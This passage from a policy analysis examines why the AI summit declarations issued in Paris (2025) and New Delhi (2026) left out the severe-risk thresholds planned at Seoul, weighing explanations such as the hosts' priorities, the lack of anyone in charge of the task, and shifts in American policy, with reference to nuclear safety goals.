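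Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September 2026 to establish a narrower channel with China, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful after something has gone wrong, whereas a threshold is meant to make a developer act earlier. But the two governments would have to agree on which incidents are worth reporting, and that definition could later help them describe a dangerous capability.

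The theme of the June 2027 summit in Geneva, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", leaves open whether the summit will work on thresholds. The Swiss government has supported both the Seoul plan to develop thresholds and the two later declarations that left them out. As host, it can put thresholds into the first draft of the Geneva declaration. If it does not, another government will have to ask for them during the negotiations.

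## Why did the recommendations gain so little formal uptake?

The best-supported explanations are that the hosts had other aims for their summits and that nobody was responsible for turning the Seoul pledge into a text. None of the drafters appears to have explained publicly why the declarations left out thresholds, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of dates, drafts, and comparisons with promises that governments did carry out.

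| Rank | Explanation | Support for Paris | Support for New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hosts had other aims | Strong | Strong |
| 2 | Nobody owned the task | Strong | Moderate |
| 3 | Wide agreement favours vague text | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4 | American policy changed | Weak | Moderate |
| 5 | The science was not ready | Moderate | Weak |
| 6 | The recommendations came too late | Moderate | Weak |
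| 7 | Companies preferred to set their own thresholds | Weak | Weak |
| 8 | Civil society was divided | Weak | Weak |

The ratings are judgements, and several explanations can be true at once. The order of events comes first because most of the other tests depend on it.

### The drafting calendar

A recommendation cannot influence a text that governments have already settled. If lateness was the main problem, early recommendations should have gained more formal uptake than late ones.

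The EU's paperwork is the clearest evidence of when the Paris text closed, because the European Commission needed the member states' approval to endorse it. The official dates from November 2024 to 6 February 2025 come from two Council of the European Union documents, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) and *End of written procedure* (2025).

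| Date | Official steps | Recommendations and research |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Ministers at Seoul plan to develop proposals before Paris | |
| July to October 2024 | | OECD consultation and expert survey |
| November 2024 | On the 19th, the Commission tells member states that it intends to endorse the summit's statements | The Berkeley team publishes its draft, and the Future of Life Institute sends interim recommendations |
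| December 2024 | On the 2nd, the Council authorises the Commission to negotiate | The Berkeley team holds its online workshop |
| January 2025 | The Commission shows drafts to national delegations on the 14th, 21st and 31st | The Future Society's consultation report and the *International AI Safety Report* come out |
| 4 February 2025 | The Commission submits the final text for approval | |
| 5 and 6 February 2025 | Member states vote in writing, finishing at 19:09 on the second day | The Future of Life Institute publishes its final recommendations on the 6th |
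| 10 and 11 February 2025 | The summit takes place | |
| 29 August 2025 | | Schuett and colleagues publish the full survey |

The Future of Life Institute published its final recommendations two days after the EU received the finished text. The Berkeley team published its final version, with its numerical tests for weapons, the same month, so neither had much chance of changing the wording.

All the EU delegations voted in favour. Italy added a short statement that it would decide later whether to join the public-interest AI platform, because too few details were available. By then, a government could record a concern but could not easily reopen the text.

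However, governments had known about their own pledge for almost eight months when the Commission showed delegations the first of these drafts. Delegations could comment in writing, and the Commission revised the text in response. They had three weeks to ask for a sentence on thresholds, but there is no public sign that any did. They could have asked to continue the Seoul work without the Berkeley team's final numbers.

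Lateness is an even weaker explanation for New Delhi. The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, more than four months before the Council circulated the revised draft in February 2026, yet the declaration included no red lines. Governments would still have had to draft the limits, but they had time to do so.

### The hosts had other aims

Critics of the summits most often explain this by saying that the hosts had other priorities, and some supporters agree. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) describes the French event as partly an attempt to make Europe a leading developer of AI and attract investment. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) says that India wanted to lead the Global South and offer a "third way" between the American and Chinese approaches, while still depending on large technology companies for infrastructure.

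If the hosts' aims decided the outcome, we would expect the hosts to have chosen their agenda before other pressures arose, and to have left out safety topics that were easy to include as well as difficult ones like thresholds.

France had dropped "safety" from the summit's name by May 2024, more than five months before the American election. The Seoul ministers' statement from that month already used the name "AI Action Summit" for the next meeting, in a passage that Transformer quoted. French officials had also said by then that safety would be one of five topics.

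The Paris statement did not single out thresholds for omission. It also left out the *International AI Safety Report*, as Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary*. The report would have been easy to include because it required no further agreement. Governments had commissioned it, the scientists had finished it, and the French technology minister had co-written a foreword.

The programme followed the same priorities. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They report that the programme had no follow-up session for the companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks by the summit. France could have held such a session without asking any government to accept a limit.

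Shortly before the summit, Anne Bouverot, its chief organiser, told an interviewer, "There's already quite a lot of commitments for AI companies." She wanted to streamline the existing promises and make them compatible rather than collect new ones. This is the closest thing to a direct explanation from the French side, although she was referring to companies' promises, not the ministers' pledge.

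Thresholds could have fitted French aims. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* argued that they suited a summit whose organiser wanted "concrete actions". Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that countries receiving help with AI commit to good safety practice in return. The summit statement reflects what France chose to prioritise.

India was unlikely to add thresholds to its draft because of its domestic AI policy. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, under the country's AI governance guidelines regulators should "avoid compliance-heavy regimes" and favour "techno-legal" approaches, which build rules into the technology itself. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) see the New Delhi summit as continuing the shift in Paris from governance and safety to innovation and national AI companies.

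The main weakness of this explanation is that a host writes the first draft but does not decide the final text alone. Any of the other Seoul signatories could have asked for a sentence on thresholds. French and Indian priorities also can't explain why the 27 governments did not produce a proposal between May 2024 and the summit.

### Nobody owned the task

The main evidence for this explanation is the wording of the Seoul pledge, in which the ministers did not name an institution or a lead country. CFG saw the gap before Paris and wanted the summit series to fill it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), which treats the Paris summit as still to come, discusses the same weakness in the series as a whole. It recommends more permanent arrangements, as long as the summits remain flexible.

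One way to test the explanation is to compare the pledge with other promises from Seoul and Paris that did have someone in charge.

| Promise | Who was responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final scientific report on AI safety | Yoshua Bengio and a panel of experts | Published in January 2025, before the Paris summit |
| Company safety frameworks | Each company | Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one by December 2025 |
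| Platform for public-interest AI | Nine founding countries | Launched at the Paris summit |
| Proposals on severe-risk thresholds | Nobody | None published |

The comparison with the scientific report supports the explanation that work on thresholds stalled for lack of a leader, but somewhat exaggerates the effect. The scientists had to summarise research, while governments working on thresholds would have had to decide how much danger to accept. Ministers may also have appointed a leader for the report because they cared about it more. If so, the work on thresholds lacked a leader partly because ministers were less committed to it.

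Political changes made it less likely that anyone would volunteer. Britain, which had promoted the pledge most, elected a new government in July 2024. South Korea, which had co-chaired the Seoul summit with Britain, was in crisis from December, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and parliament impeached him. The French government fell the same month. Civil servants can keep working on an assigned project through such changes, but a minister has to adopt a project that hasn't been assigned to anyone.

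The New Delhi summit had a working group on safe and trusted AI, but the organisers had assigned it work other than thresholds. A safety working group is therefore not enough to get thresholds formally taken up unless its remit includes them.

Some AI safety institutes also changed direction. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The government wanted it to focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than bias or freedom of speech.

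In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center works with companies on voluntary standards and tests models for risks to national security. It is also meant to guard against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome for American technology.

Both changes came too late to affect the Paris statement. The British change should have made thresholds more relevant, because help with chemical and biological weapons was one of the two severe risks the ministers had described. The American change better explains the inaction before New Delhi, because an institute instructed to resist foreign rules was unlikely to help draft international limits.

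### Wide agreement favours vague text

The more governments a host wants to include, the more objections it has to accommodate. CSIS made this point about Paris. In New Delhi, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters, "We are just trying to maximize the number", and said he hoped for more than 80 countries, according to Common Dreams (2026). He also described a "huge consensus" on the declaration, so by then India was collecting endorsements for a finished text.

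This explanation predicts that texts with more endorsers will be less specific about danger.

| Text | Endorsers | Most specific passage on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Names misuse and problems of control as possible sources of substantial risk |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Notes the companies' safety commitments |
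| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Describes two severe risks and plans proposals on thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None; the one risk it names is to the integrity of information |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | None |

The number of endorsers alone does not explain how vague each text was. The two largest groups produced the vaguest texts, but the leaders' declaration at Seoul had the fewest endorsers and no plan for thresholds, while the ministers' statement had more than twice as many endorsers and included one.

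Four summits are also too few to isolate the effect of size. The number of endorsers grew as the hosts changed, the American government changed and the agenda moved away from safety. Any of these changes could have made the texts vaguer, and the shift in agenda may have attracted more countries. The United States and China both supported the Bletchley declaration, so involving rival powers did not prevent governments from naming severe risks.

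The need for wide agreement helps explain why no declaration contained a limit, but it doesn't explain why no smaller group proposed one, because a host can combine a broad declaration with a more specific agreement among fewer countries. In Paris, nine countries founded the public-interest AI platform while the rest only supported the statement, so Italy could endorse the statement and postpone its decision on the platform. In New Delhi, 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter on access to AI resources. A few governments could have announced work on thresholds in the same way.

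### American policy changed

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in a RUSI commentary that the Paris summit was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities". Torchio also links the summit's failures on safety to Donald Trump's return to office. On this view, France and others gave up on thresholds because the new administration opposed that kind of regulation.

The American refusal to sign on 11 February 2025 cannot have caused the omission of thresholds, because the text dated 30 January already lacked them. Trump had won the election on 5 November 2024 and taken office on 20 January 2025, ten days before the date of that text.

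France may have anticipated American objections and removed thresholds early. The Trump administration gave a clear signal on its first day in office, when it revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which contained the American compute threshold. EU delegations had seen a draft six days earlier. If that draft turned out to include thresholds, it would suggest that someone removed them as the administration's position became clear. If it didn't, France would have to have guessed that position between the election and mid-January for this explanation to hold.

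The leaked draft makes such caution look unlikely. France kept the draft's references to inclusivity, sustainability and the United Nations in the final text, although they were more obviously at odds with the new administration's views. A host trying to please Washington would probably have changed those first.

The Biden administration signed the pledge but proposed no thresholds in its remaining eight months. The election does not explain that earlier inaction, though it may have ended any chance of American leadership on thresholds.

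American policy is a more plausible explanation for New Delhi than for Paris. The administration's opposition to global governance was well known, and the Indian hosts had a strong reason to avoid a second American refusal. A refusal still seemed possible on the eve of the declaration, when Common Dreams reported that the United States would apparently not endorse it. The final text contained little that Washington disliked, and the United States did endorse it. But evidence is lacking that anyone proposed thresholds and then dropped them to secure American support.

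### The science was not ready

Schuett and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed agreed thresholds should be justified, but not on how to justify a specific one. Of the nine methods in the survey, respondents most favoured basing capability thresholds on threat models, which describe how someone could use an AI system to cause harm. They least favoured basing risk thresholds on people's preferences. A government that wanted to announce a numerical threshold therefore had no accepted way to choose one.

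Koessler and colleagues also considered risk estimates too unreliable for deciding whether a company should release a model. They recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, with risk thresholds as guidance. But they still wanted regulators to explore risk thresholds, since regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set them.

Scientific uncertainty alone does not seem to explain the low uptake. Governments could have cited it and asked for research, or described a dangerous capability without a number. The Paris signatories did none of this, and the New Delhi declaration only noted the importance of "deepening our understanding" of security. Companies wrote capability thresholds, and the EU's code set rules for them, with the same imperfect evidence.

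Many experts also supported thresholds despite the uncertainty. In a survey cited in a Tech Policy Press article on AI oversight, they rated intolerable-risk thresholds among the best measures against systemic risks from general-purpose AI. Some commented that the thresholds' effectiveness might depend on legitimate third parties choosing them.

American history partly supports the reply at the Paris panel that nuclear power was also new when regulators began discussing limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed safety goals for public comment in February 1982, began a two-year trial of them in March 1983, and issued the final goals in August 1986.

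One of the final goals concerned people living near a plant. Their risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. If other accidents killed 500 people in a million each year, for instance, the limit would be:

500 × 0.001 = 0.5 deaths per million people per year

The regulators chose that limit by comparing it with risks people already faced, so they did not need a long record of reactor disasters to set it. They did need estimates of reactor risk to check whether a plant met it. A regulator could set a limit for AI in the same way, but would have even more trouble estimating the risk.

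The goals were partly a reaction to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though. They grew out of recommendations by the presidential commission on the accident, according to Travers (2001) in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. American companies had already operated commercial reactors for about two decades when the accident happened. The goals were also "not a regulation", although they influenced later regulatory decisions.

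The nuclear example therefore shows that officials can propose a limit, test it and revise it while much is still uncertain. But the Americans had a permanent regulator in charge and took four and a half years from proposal to final text, whereas the Seoul ministers allowed nine months and put nobody in charge. Uncertainty was a good reason not to adopt a final number in Paris, but governments could still have published a provisional one for discussion.

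### Companies preferred to set their own thresholds

Alanoca and Okolo report that critics accused the New Delhi summit of "corporate capture", meaning that companies had too much influence over the agenda. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the second day of the summits had consistently been for closed discussions between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society present. If corporate pressure had kept thresholds out, leaked drafts, company submissions or officials' accounts might contain evidence of it.

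There is no public evidence that a company asked France, India or any other government to leave thresholds out of a declaration. Some may have done so, since private meetings leave few records. Without direct evidence, an explanation based on company influence has to rely on what companies wanted and who they could talk to.

Companies had reasons to prefer their own limits. Private-sector respondents to the OECD-backed survey were less supportive than others of telling an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold. Schuett and colleagues also found that these respondents leaned against separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download, scoring -0.42 compared with 0.52 for everyone else. Such thresholds would have mattered to Meta and Mistral. However, the survey had very few private-sector respondents.

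Companies also went into the summits with an arrangement that suited them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. As long as governments proposed no thresholds, the companies' own remained the only ones, so companies may never have needed to lobby against the pledge.

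The closest known case of lobbying was over the EU's AI Act, when Mistral and the French government both pushed for softer rules. This suggests that France already agreed with Mistral, its leading AI company. If so, Mistral would not have had to persuade the government again before the summit, and the case supports the explanation about the host's aims at least as much as the one about lobbying.

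Some evidence also points the other way. Anthropic's chief executive criticised Paris for doing too little, and Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the panel on thresholds. US Vice President JD Vance suspected that large companies wanted more safety regulation. In his Paris speech, as quoted by eTrade for all, he warned that a "massive incumbent" asking for such rules might be trying to protect itself from competitors.

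### Civil society was divided

Many campaigners had other priorities. Before Paris, more than 100 organisations signed a joint statement whose five demands appear in Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit*, a notice by a Greek digital-rights group:

- phase out fossil fuels
- keep computing within limits
- make supply chains responsible
- let people participate on equal terms
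- improve transparency

Thresholds for severe risks were not among these priorities. The priorities were similar at New Delhi, where Amnesty International drew attention to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. Deshmukh and colleagues complained that the formal promises from earlier summits covered only "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and largely neglected work, competition and children's safety.

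Some academics were glad that existential risk was getting less attention. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, called the Paris statement a "welcome shift" from rhetoric about existential threats. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, writing in Tech Policy Press, saw an opportunity to marginalise existential risk "once and for all". Even the Berkeley team's *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warned that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities could distract from harms that AI already causes.

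A host could have used these disagreements to justify ignoring advocates of thresholds. But groups with other priorities did not do much better, which suggests that the division was not decisive. Governments avoided firm limits on present harms as well as on severe future ones. The Paris signatories welcomed an observatory to study AI's energy use but did not promise to phase out fossil fuels or limit computing. Amnesty said that the New Delhi summit had produced no concrete commitments to stop the practices Amnesty opposed.

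The groups also disagreed more about which dangers deserved attention than about thresholds. Deshmukh and colleagues objected to voluntary promises because such promises let companies carry on as before, which is also a common argument for government-set thresholds. A cap on computing might have served both groups by limiting the electricity used to train large models and slowing the development of the most capable ones.
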